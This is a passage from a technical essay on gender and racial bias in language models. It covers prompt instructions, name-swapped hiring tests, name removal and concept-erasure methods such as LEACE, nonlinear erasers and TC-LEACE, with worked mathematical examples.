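The closest published tests concern decisions instead of stated guesses. *DemoShapley* (2024) had a model predict people's incomes from census records, with 16 or 32 examples in the prompt. Gender bias in the predictions generally rose as the examples became more unbalanced between men and women. *DR.GAP* (2025) places a single worked example before every question. It picks the example that produces the least gender bias in a trial run, from candidates that don't reduce the model's accuracy. So examples can change how much a cue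 matters. For the accountant, an employer could try pairs of invented candidates with the same experience, the same score and different colleges. Choosing the pairs would take some care, since *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that the usual techniques for picking examples often select only for accuracy, not fairness.

### Telling a model not to guess

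Instructions are simpler than examples, and there is more evidence about them. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that reveal almost nothing about their writers, such as "How do I improve my credit score?" The questions covered education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, and the researchers had removed any with names, pronouns or cultural references. The models had to guess the writer's gender (male or female), race (Black or White), income (low or high), location (urban or rural) and education (low or high).

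For each attribute *A*, the researchers calculated a response rate:

*RR*<sub>A</sub> = *R*<sub>A</sub> / *Q*

*Q* is the number of questions, and *R*<sub>A</sub> is the number for which the model picked one of the options instead of answering "unknown" or something similar. Because the questions contain no real evidence, the ideal rate is zero.

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed each of the five attributes close to 100% of the time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Larger models didn't consistently abstain more, and some models abstained often only on the most sensitive attributes. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, rarely guessed race or gender but guessed education for more than 95% of the questions. When models did guess, they mostly chose male, White, high-income, urban and well-educated. They also gave reasons for their guesses. One answer described a user who asked what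 to know before going on a cruise as probably a woman, because she was planning her holiday in advance.

The near-100% rates are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because a model that guessed was partly following the prompt, which told it to "decide on the best options" and did not offer "unknown" as one of them. GPT-5 had to depart from the requested format to abstain.

Panda and colleagues then added an instruction not to make assumptions based on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the question contained no clear clues. Guesses about race and gender almost disappeared. Most of the remaining guesses were about education, usually "high", and Claude 3.5 Haiku also kept guessing income and location more than the other models did. Perhaps the models treated a well-written question as a clue to its writer's education. The new prompt both discouraged guessing and gave the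 models a way to decline, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more, but a developer could easily do both.

The researchers also tested whether the guesses affected ordinary answers. They had three models answer each question normally, then again for a male user and for a female user, and measured how much the texts differed in meaning. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed that the writer was male, its normal answer was slightly closer to the male version (an average distance of 0.93, against 0.96 for the female version). When it had guessed female, its normal answer was closer to the female version (0.95 against 0.97). The other two models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the guess shapes the answer, but the question's topic could explain both the guess and the style of the answer. A question about mutual funds might lead a model to write drily and, separately,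 to guess that a man is asking. The researchers report no such comparison for the prompt that told models to abstain, so the normal answers may have stayed the same under that prompt.

### Telling a model to be fair

An employer usually wants a score and never asks the model for the applicant's gender. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested an instruction in this setting. They took 60 anonymised American résumés from finance and healthcare and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. Five models then scored each résumé from 1 to 10 for two jobs, such as doctor and nurse, under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. With three versions of the prompt, this came to 43,200 requests.

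Candidates with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, a small difference that could still decide between two otherwise close candidates. The researchers then told the models to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" and not to infer gender from the name. The estimated reduction in the gap was 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction probably removed less than half of the gap and may have removed none. The gap narrowed somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and widened in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tried only one wording, and another might have worked better.

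Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tried two other prompts on older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found that neither consistently reduced bias. One prompt told the model to uphold the company's values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly, and the other asked for reasons. They used 120 résumés from 24 industries, with either typically male and female names or neutral names followed by pronouns. Under the ordinary prompt, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, though most of them recommended lower pay for women.

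The diversity prompt seems to have increased bias in some cases. When candidates' pronouns followed their names, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions did not differ significantly by gender under the ordinary prompt (*p* = 0.26), but they differed overwhelmingly once Gerszberg and colleagues added the statement about diversity. Such a statement could easily act as a request to favour some groups, so it is a weaker test of instructions than the Japanese one. Asking for reasons, which an employer might do to make hiring more transparent, also made the models between 15% and 40% less likely to hire anyone.

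Other researchers have found that anti-bias prompts can stop working once realistic details about the company are added.

### Why a guess is easier to control than a score

The instruction may have worked in DAIQ and failed in the hiring study because the models had to do different things to follow it. The wording probably doesn't explain the difference, since the Japanese instruction was if anything more explicit. When someone asks for a person's gender, the model can comply by writing "Unknown". When someone asks for a score, the model has to give the number it would have given if the name had been different. But it has only one version of the résumé, and a score of 7 doesn't show whether the name raised it from 6. Developers face the same problem in training, because they can easily spot and discourage a stated guess about race but need a paired test to detect a biased score.

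This fits Neplenbroek and colleagues' probe results, in which models that almost never named a user's race when asked still had activations that had moved towards one. It also partly fits the Bank of England's mortgage study, where a prompt that mentioned names made Gemma approve far more White applicants than Black ones. Instructions can clearly change how much a name affects a decision, but it may be easier to get a model to use a cue than to ignore one.

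The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the studies differ in other ways. DAIQ's questions contained almost no cues, whereas a first name is a very strong cue to gender, and a model might be less likely to abstain when it is confident. A better test, which none of these three studies ran, would give the same models the same résumés and instruction, then ask for the candidate's gender in one run and a score in another.

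### Removing the name

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used a privacy filter from OpenAI to replace the name on each résumé with a placeholder before giving the résumé to the model. In the four models they could evaluate this way, removing the name reduced the gender gap by 0.135 points, from an original gap of 0.139. They excluded GPT-4o because it refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. An employer who added the filter without checking for refusals might have lost a large share of the evaluations.

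Comparing the filter with the instruction is a little unfair, because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Once the filter had removed the name, the two versions were identical, so any remaining gap could only be noise. (Identical résumés received different scores about 17% of the time, even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable.) The result shows that removing a cue completely is more reliable than asking a model to ignore it, but not that removing names makes hiring fair.

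Real résumés contain cues besides names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) created 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, adding details that suggest a gender or an ethnicity but no names. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues' summary of its findings, hobbies and languages can still introduce bias after names are removed. Staab and colleagues' anonymiser had a similar problem with Reddit comments.

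Some of these cues are also qualifications. An employer can judge an accountant without knowing her name, but "Spelman College" identifies where she got her degree. Replacing it with "a four-year college" would force the employer to treat all four-year colleges alike.

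## Erasing an attribute from a model's internal representations

Concept erasure edits the model's activations to try to remove whatever reveals the applicant's race while keeping the rest. The words "Spelman College" stay on the résumé. Unlike an instruction to the model, erasure can come with a mathematical guarantee, but only against certain kinds of probe.

### From one gender direction to many

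Researchers first tried erasing an attribute from word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction from the differences between pairs of vectors such as "he" and "she", and removed every gender-neutral word's component along it. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that the method mostly hid the bias, because gender information remained elsewhere in the vectors.

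Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used probes to find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe to predict gender and then subtracts each vector's component along the probe's direction *w* (scaled to length one):

*h*′ = *h* − (*w·h*)*w*

Now *w·h*′ is zero for every word, so the probe can no longer predict gender. A new probe can usually still predict it from some other direction, so the method trains one on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance.

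Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on 15,000 common English words, half strongly associated with men and half with women. A linear probe initially separated the two halves perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, about the same as guessing, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

Each round also removes a dimension that may have carried useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection, along the line between the two groups' average vectors, protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds did and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

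### Linear guardedness

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that one projection is enough. It defines activations as *linearly guarding* an attribute if no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. If 60% of applicants are women, for example, the best constant guess is that each applicant has a 60% chance of being a woman. The definition covers every convex loss, meaning any loss for which the average of two predictions never scores worse than the average of their losses. Squared error and the log loss used to train most probes are both convex.

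Linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same mean activation. To see why equal means are enough, take any linear predictor *w·h + b*. Its average prediction for women is its prediction at the women's mean, and the same is true for men, so equal means give equal averages. Because the loss is convex, replacing each person's prediction with their group's average can't increase the total loss. Everyone then has the same prediction, so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor.

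Conversely, suppose the means differ. Start from the best constant guess under log loss, which is *p*, the share of women, and ask how the loss changes as the weights *w* move away from zero. The gradient is

−*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>women</sub> − *m*<sub>men</sub>)

where the *m*s are the group means. This is zero only if the means are equal. Otherwise, a small step in the direction of the difference lowers the loss, and the linear predictor beats the constant guess.

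This guarantee covers only linear probes trained with a convex loss. Suppose that along some direction every man's activation sits at 0, while half the women sit at −1 and half at +1. Both means are 0, so a linear probe trained with log loss gives everyone the same prediction. But a probe that squares the position first identifies everyone correctly. A linear rule can also do better than chance. If there are as many women as men, labelling everyone above 0.5 "woman" and everyone else "man" is right 75% of the time, which doesn't contradict the theorem because accuracy isn't a convex loss. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, and may not carry over exactly to new people.

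### How LEACE equalises the means

Many edits would make the means equal, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest one. Among all edits that consist of a linear transformation and a shift, it has the lowest average squared distance between the old and new activations:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*<sup>−1</sup>*PW*(*h* − *m*)

Here *m* is the mean of all the activations. For an attribute with two groups, the formula works in three steps:

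1. Subtract *m* and multiply by *W*, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. This "whitens" the activations, so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Find the line between the two groups' means in the whitened space. The matrix *P* keeps only the part of the activation that lies along it.
3. Multiply by *W*<sup>−1</sup> to undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original activation.

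For example, suppose an activation has only two coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. Two groups of equal size have means that differ by (1, 1). We want to edit an activation at (2, 0), measured from the overall mean.

Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which halves the first and leaves the second unchanged. The activation becomes (1, 0), and the difference between the means becomes (0.5, 1). The part of (1, 0) that lies along (0.5, 1) is 0.4 × (0.5, 1) = (0.2, 0.4). Undoing the whitening doubles the first coordinate, giving (0.4, 0.4). LEACE subtracts this from the original activation, (2, 0), to get (1.6, −0.4).

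Plain orthogonal projection skips the whitening. The part of (2, 0) that lies along (1, 1) is (1, 1), so the activation moves to (1, −1), which is further from where it started than with whitening.

Both methods subtract some multiple of (1, 1). If the activation is (*x*, *y*), the multiple is 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* for LEACE and 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* for orthogonal projection. Any two weights that add up to 1 would equalise the group means, because these differ by 1 in each coordinate. LEACE puts more weight on the second coordinate because it varies less, so a difference of 1 there is stronger evidence of which group someone belongs to. The multiple has a variance of 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8 for LEACE and 1.25 for orthogonal projection. Since (1, 1) has a squared length of 2, the expected squared changes are 1.6 and 2.5 respectively.

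LEACE still loses some information. It moves both (2, 0) and (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.4), because the two activations differ by exactly (1, 1). If two people in the same group differed in this way for a reason unrelated to the attribute, the model could no longer tell them apart.

### Gender in biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They used short professional biographies labeled with gender and profession, and took one activation per biography from BERT's last layer. After LEACE removed a single direction, a linear probe could no longer predict gender better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted profession from the activations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

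They also checked whether the classifier treated men and women differently. For each profession, they compared how often it recognised the women in that profession with how often it recognised the men. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, so about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared. Equal means across all the biographies don't prevent a classifier from finding gender among nurses alone, for instance, which matters when the attribute is correlated with the task. (A variant of LEACE called SPLINCE, from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), adds a constraint meant to protect information that the task needs.)

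### What a nonlinear probe can still read

LEACE's biggest weakness is that it protects only against linear probes. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) measured how much of the erased attribute a small neural network could recover. One test used 176,000 tweets, half in African-American English and half in Standard American English, and the task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad. The dialect label is named "race" in the dataset, although it records how a tweet is written, not how its author identifies. A second test used the biographies.

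| Eraser | Dialect accuracy (tweets) | Mood accuracy (tweets) | Gender accuracy (biographies) | Profession accuracy (biographies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 75.8% | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 84.5% | 75.7% | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD | 57.2% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 65.5% |

Chance accuracy is 50% for dialect and 53.5% for gender, so LEACE removed less than a tenth of the network's advantage over guessing on the tweets, and even less on the biographies. Its minimal edit is a disadvantage here because it equalises the two groups' means and leaves almost everything else about them unchanged.

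FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD are nonlinear erasers, which try to make the groups indistinguishable to any kind of probe. They brought probe accuracy much closer to chance. Task accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points on the tweets and by 14 to 29 on the biographies. The two dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, but many professions are mostly male or mostly female, so an eraser that removes every trace of gender is likely to remove information about the profession too.

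### How nonlinear erasers work

LEOPARD is Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method. Like the linear methods, it projects activations onto a smaller space, but it chooses the space so that the whole distribution of activations is the same for both groups. To measure how far apart two distributions are, it uses a similarity score *k* for pairs of activations, which is 1 for identical ones and falls towards 0 as they get further apart:

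*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*σ*²)

It then adds the average similarity within the first group to the average similarity within the second, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the distributions match, pairs from different groups are on average as similar as pairs from the same group, and the result is zero. In the earlier example, with men at 0 and women at −1 and +1, the result is about 0.35 (with *σ* = 1), so this measure detects a difference that comparing the means would miss.

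LEOPARD adjusts the projection step by step to reduce this number. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer erases more. For the result in the table, LEOPARD kept only 15 of the 300 dimensions of the tweet representations, which helps explain why it lost more accuracy on mood than the others. FaRM and KRaM instead train a neural network to spread out the activations within each group until they no longer cluster by group.

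Whether an attacker's accuracy stays near chance depends on how hard the attacker tries. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained each attacking network for at most 20 iterations. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used several kinds of nonlinear probe and reported the accuracy of the best one. After they applied the best earlier erasure method to BERT's activations, the most accurate probe still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the task and on whether they had fine-tuned BERT. The two studies differ in other ways, including how they represented the tweets, but a developer should probably treat the 54% in the table as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

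Some of those earlier erasers compute a fixed set of nonlinear features from each activation and then apply linear erasure to the features. Akbari and colleagues point out that this stops a linear probe from reading the attribute from those features, but a probe that combines them nonlinearly could still recover it. Their method, Obliviator, uses a broader measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is based on functions of the activation whose values are correlated with the attribute, such as the square of the position in the example with men at 0. It adds up the squares of these relationships. With a suitable choice of similarity score, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the attribute are statistically independent, in which case no probe can beat chance.

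Obliviator trains a series of small networks, each of which slightly lowers HSIC with the attribute while keeping it high with the original activation and, if labels are available, with the task. Between these steps, it rearranges the activations to make the information worth keeping easier to find. In every setting Akbari and colleagues tried, it reduced accuracy at predicting the attribute to near chance. When profession labels were available, erasing gender lowered accuracy on profession only a little for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, but much more for BERT. This loss therefore depends partly on how a model mixes gender with profession, and may shrink as models improve.

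Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the cost further with an autoencoder. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a new vector *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *h* from *z* and the person's gender. The training minimises

‖*h* − decoder(*z*, gender)‖² + *λ* HSIC(*z*, gender)

Because the decoder receives the gender separately, *z* only needs to contain everything else. On the biographies with BERT, this left gender accuracy at about 56% and profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it used profession labels. On Llama's activations, the new method kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was still around 63%, so the erasure was less complete.

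Simai and colleagues also proved that if the decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly, and *z* is independent of gender across the whole population, then no probe can read gender from *z*, and *z* keeps all the other information. The proof assumes that the other information is independent of gender, which isn't true of professions. Training on a limited sample also may not achieve either condition. So the theorem gives conditions for success, but the evidence that a given eraser has succeeded is still that the probes people tried couldn't read gender from *z*.

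Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find what to remove. Such encryption seems unlikely for an attribute like gender in a biography, but the possibility suggests that, in practice, people will still judge nonlinear erasure by whether the probes they have tried can recover the attribute.

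### Erasing at every layer

In all these tests, the erased activation went to a new classifier, but when the language model produces the answer, the activation goes to the model's remaining layers, which are nonlinear. If a developer applies LEACE after layer 10, layer 11 could in principle recover gender as the squaring probe does and write it back into the activations along a new direction.

Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at the input to every layer. LEACE suits this purpose because its output is still an ordinary activation that the next layer can use, whereas Obliviator and the autoencoder's encoder produce vectors in a new format. (Simai and colleagues' decoder can turn its vectors back into activations, and they used it to make a model's text less toxic as it was being generated.)

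The developer has to fit the erasers in layer order. Editing the first layer changes the activations that reach the second, so an eraser fitted to the unedited model might miss some of the attribute. Concept scrubbing fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, passes the edited activations to the next layer, and repeats these steps through the last layer.

Belrose and colleagues tested this on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to measure how well seven models still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). Scrubbing raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score from 0.69 to 1.73, compared with 2.90 for predictions based only on token frequencies, without context. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model went from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 it would get from token frequencies alone.

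Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the models seem to rely heavily on parts of speech. However, the random directions probably account for less of the variation in the activations than the part-of-speech directions do, so the difference may come partly from the size of the edit rather than the loss of the concept.

The choice of eraser mattered a lot. The SAL method, which also equalises the means but without whitening, raised LLaMA's score to 3.24. Using only SAL would have made the model seem to depend on parts of speech much more than it does. Belrose and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated the 2021 experiment by Elazar and colleagues on BERT, editing one layer at a time. Iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions but still left some part-of-speech information, and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions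 and did the most damage at layer 11.

Another drawback of whitening is that LEACE can make a vector longer, which orthogonal projection never does. In the worked example, LEACE moves (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.4), increasing its length from about 1.41 to about 1.65. In some models, vectors grew so much at particular layers that the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with just enough orthogonal projection to stop the growth, which still keeps the means equal.

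Scrubbing gender or race would presumably harm a model much less than scrubbing parts of speech, since writing any sentence requires information about nouns and verbs. But Belrose and colleagues didn't test this. Their gender experiment edited only BERT's last layer, and they list narrower concepts as future work.

### Labels for every token

To fit LEACE, a developer needs activations labeled for the attribute. Labeling was easy for the biographies given to BERT because each had one activation and one gender. Concept scrubbing edits every token, so every token needs a label. Belrose and colleagues could generate part-of-speech labels automatically with spaCy, a free program that tags each word in a text.

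Race and home town are harder to label in this way because they are attributes of people, not words. A résumé might mention the applicant, a former manager and a referee, and it isn't obvious whose race the label for "managed" should record. The developer could label every token with the applicant's race, but models like LLaMA process text from left to right, so the activations before "Spelman" can't reflect that cue. Including them would pull the two groups' means closer together and make the difference harder to estimate. The difference might also reflect the subject of the text. If the Black applicants in the sample were more often accountants, for example, LEACE would partly erase information about accounting.

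Generating text adds a difficulty, because the model also computes activations for the words it writes. When it summarises the accountant's résumé, its activations for the word "she" or "candidate" in the summary can carry information about her race. An eraser fitted to résumés may not work as well on summaries, and labelling the summaries raises the same questions. Pairs of invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name avoid some of these problems, but they capture only what the name reveals.

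Even one label per person can be hard to get. People often don't report their race or religion, and the law may restrict a company that wants to collect this information.

### Erasing without attribute labels

In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the labels with text that people wrote about themselves. They used four communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where many users write a short "About me" profile. The task was to predict from a question and an answer whether other users found the answer helpful.

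Their method, H-SAL, runs a model on each answer to get an activation *x*, and on the profile of the person who wrote it to get an activation *a*. It then computes a matrix that records how the two vary together (after centring both on zero):

*Ω* = (1/*n*) Σ *xa*<sup>T</sup>

H-SAL uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in *x* most strongly related to the profiles, then removes the top 50. If profiles mention cities, employers and native languages, the removed directions should include those that reveal these things in an answer. Shao and colleagues used labels for country, gender and other attributes only to check the results and to fit ordinary SAL for comparison.

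For each attribute, they measured the gap between groups in how often the classifier judged answers correctly. These are averages over BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in percentage points for the gap and per cent for accuracy:

| Attribute and community | Gap: no erasure | Gap: SAL (labels) | Gap: H-SAL (profiles) | Accuracy: no erasure | Accuracy: SAL | Accuracy: H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
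| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 65.1 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 57.1 |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 61.7 |

H-SAL often did as well as the method that had the labels, and sometimes better, especially for country. Removing 50 random directions changed the gaps much less in most cases. H-SAL did worse where profiles probably say little about the attribute, such as how active someone is on the English site. For gender, H-SAL made little difference on Super User and slightly widened a gap on Stack Overflow that had been close to zero.

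The comparison with SAL is slightly uneven because SAL removed far fewer directions, which may help to explain both H-SAL's smaller gaps and its lower accuracy. Guessing would be right half the time, so even a small drop in accuracy can be a large part of what the classifier gains over guessing. On Mathematics, in the test for country, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%, a loss of about a third of that gain.

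H-SAL also lacks LEACE's guarantee that the groups' means will be equal on the data used for fitting. It removes the attribute only to the extent that the profiles and the answers reveal it along the same directions. Shao and colleagues derived a lower bound on the correlation between the answers and the attribute, given the profiles' correlation with each. Even if the directions match perfectly, when the profiles' correlation with each is 0.9, the bound guarantees only that the answers' correlation with the attribute is at least 0.62. When both are 0.7, it doesn't guarantee any positive correlation. A developer without any labels can't check how strong these correlations are.

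Finally, the developer can't choose which attribute to erase. One user on the English site mentions having a degree in linguistics and being a native speaker of American English. Being a native speaker suggests the user's nationality, while the degree may be a good reason to trust the answer, but H-SAL treats the two details alike. If an employer used applicants' cover letters in the same way, the method could remove information about an accountant's ten years of auditing experience along with information about her race.

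## When the attribute is correlated with the task

When an attribute is correlated with the task, as gender is with profession in the biographies, the correct answer itself reveals something about the attribute.

Suppose a recruitment agency has a model read the biographies of hospital staff and label each person a nurse or a doctor. Half the staff are women, and 80% of the women are nurses, compared with 30% of the men. Anyone who sees the label "nurse" can guess that the person is a woman and be right 73% of the time. Editing the model's activations can't prevent this without making the labels less accurate.

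He and colleagues distinguish two ways to infer the attribute. Let *Y* be the task label (nurse or doctor), *A* the attribute (gender) and *h*′ the edited activation. *Imputation* uses only the label, and works whenever

P(*A* | *Y*) ≠ P(*A*)

*Conditional leakage* is whatever the activation adds to that:

P(*A* | *Y*, *h*′) ≠ P(*A* | *Y*)

For example, an activation has conditional leakage if it helps someone tell female nurses from male nurses. The distinction builds on *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022), which argues that researchers should measure what an attacker can infer beyond imputation.

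### What the label gives away

He and colleagues measure both kinds of inference with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For gender, this is the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An attacker who knows only the labels can give every nurse a score of 1 and every doctor a score of 0. If we pick a woman and a man at random, the probability that she is a nurse and he is a doctor is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the attacker ranks them correctly. The probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The other 38% of the time they have the same job and tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75. In general, it is

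AUROC = ½ + |*β*|/2

where *β* is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive labels, here 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

He and colleagues call this number the *imputation ceiling*, because no attack can score above it if the activations reveal nothing beyond the label. But for the agency it is more like a floor, because as long as the agency gives out correct labels, anyone who sees them can reach 0.75, whatever the agency does to the activations.

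An attack that scores above 0.75 shows conditional leakage, but a lower score doesn't rule it out, since the attack might be bad at comparing nurses with doctors and still be good at telling women from men within each job. He and colleagues therefore also compute a *conditional AUROC*, which compares only people with the same label. This should be 0.5 if the activations add nothing beyond the label.

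Reaching 0.5 for every possible attribute is usually unrealistic. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) studied representations meant to reveal only the task label. They assumed that the input never fully determines the label, as when people disagree about whether a face is smiling. They proved that such a representation always leaks some attribute, beyond what the label reveals, at least as much as it helps with the task. They measured both as a proportional gain in accuracy over guessing. Intuitively, a representation that is good for detecting smiles will tend to show how broad a smile is, which the label "smiling" does not.

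The leaked attribute may be harmless, so the theorem doesn't rule out hiding gender in particular. But when Stadler and colleagues trained models on face photographs to hide whichever attribute had leaked most, they always found another attribute whose leakage exceeded the model's gain on its task. A developer who hides one attribute at a time may have to repeat the process for a long time.

### Why two kinds of erasure conflict

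For a single attribute such as gender, the agency could aim for one of two kinds of linear erasure. *Global* erasure, which LEACE performs, makes the average activation for all women equal to the average for all men. *Task-conditional* erasure makes the women's and men's averages equal among nurses and, separately, among doctors. He et al. proved that if the task and the attribute are associated, an edit can't achieve both kinds of erasure and still leave a linear signal for the task.

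To see why, suppose an edit has achieved task-conditional erasure, and take any linear score *s* = *w·h*′ + *b*. Nurses have the same average score, *g*<sub>1</sub>, whether they are women or men, and doctors have the same average score, *g*<sub>0</sub>. Since 80% of the women and 30% of the men are nurses, the overall averages are

women: *g*<sub>0</sub> + 0.8(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub>)

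men: *g*<sub>0</sub> + 0.3(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub>)

These differ by 0.5(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub>), or *β*(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub>) in general. Global erasure requires this difference to be zero. Since *β* isn't zero, *g*<sub>1</sub> must equal *g*<sub>0</sub>, so nurses and doctors get the same score on average and the score doesn't help tell them apart.

Nonlinear erasers face the same problem. If the edited activations are completely independent of gender but still contain information about the job, they must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the job. Simai and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that the attribute is independent of everything else. In their simulation, a slight dependence made the results only slightly worse.

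The conflict disappears when *β* = 0, but global erasure still doesn't rule out conditional leakage. Suppose gender and job are independent fair coin flips, and the activation records only whether they match. The activation alone reveals nothing about gender, but anyone who also knows the job can work out the gender exactly.

### A two-dimensional picture

He and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a two-dimensional diagram, and invented numbers can show the same thing. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 for nurses and 0 for doctors, and its second is 1 for women and 0 for men. If the average is (0.8, 1) for women and (0.3, 0) for men, the difference is (0.5, 1). The first coordinate differs only because 80% of the women are nurses, compared with 30% of the men.

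LEACE removes the direction (0.5, 1), which leaves only the first coordinate minus half the second, up to scale. Task-conditional erasure removes only (0, 1), the difference between women and men in the same job, and leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

| Person | Before erasure | After LEACE | After task-conditional erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Male nurse | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
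| Female doctor | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Male doctor | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Average for women | (0.8, 1) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average for men | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After LEACE, women and men have the same average activation, so a linear probe trained with a convex loss on the whole dataset can't predict gender from the activations. But within each job, women's activations are now 0.5 lower than men's, so someone who knows that a person is a nurse can still infer their gender from the activation.

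LEACE has also removed useful information. The gap between female nurses and male doctors has shrunk from 1 to 0.5, so with the variation found in real activations, the two groups would start to overlap. The gap between male nurses and female doctors has grown to 1.5, but these groups are smaller, so this doesn't make up for the loss.

He and colleagues derived a formula for the cost. Suppose a linear score separates nurses from doctors with an AUROC of *a* among people of the same gender, and the scores in each of the four groups follow bell curves of equal width. After LEACE, the AUROC for female nurses against male doctors is

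Φ((1 − *β*) Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*a*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *a* = 0.90 and *β* = 0.5, this comes to 0.74. The AUROC for male nurses against female doctors, which has 1 + *β* in place of 1 − *β*, rises to 0.97. Averaged over all pairs of a nurse and a doctor, the AUROC falls from 0.90 to about 0.81.

### TC-LEACE and SPLINCE

He and colleagues' alternative is Task-Conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. It starts from a way of splitting up the covariance between the activations and the attribute:

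Cov(*h*, *A*) = (1 − *q*)*c*<sub>0</sub> + *qc*<sub>1</sub> + *q*(1 − *q*)(*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>)(*ρ*<sub>1</sub> − *ρ*<sub>0</sub>)

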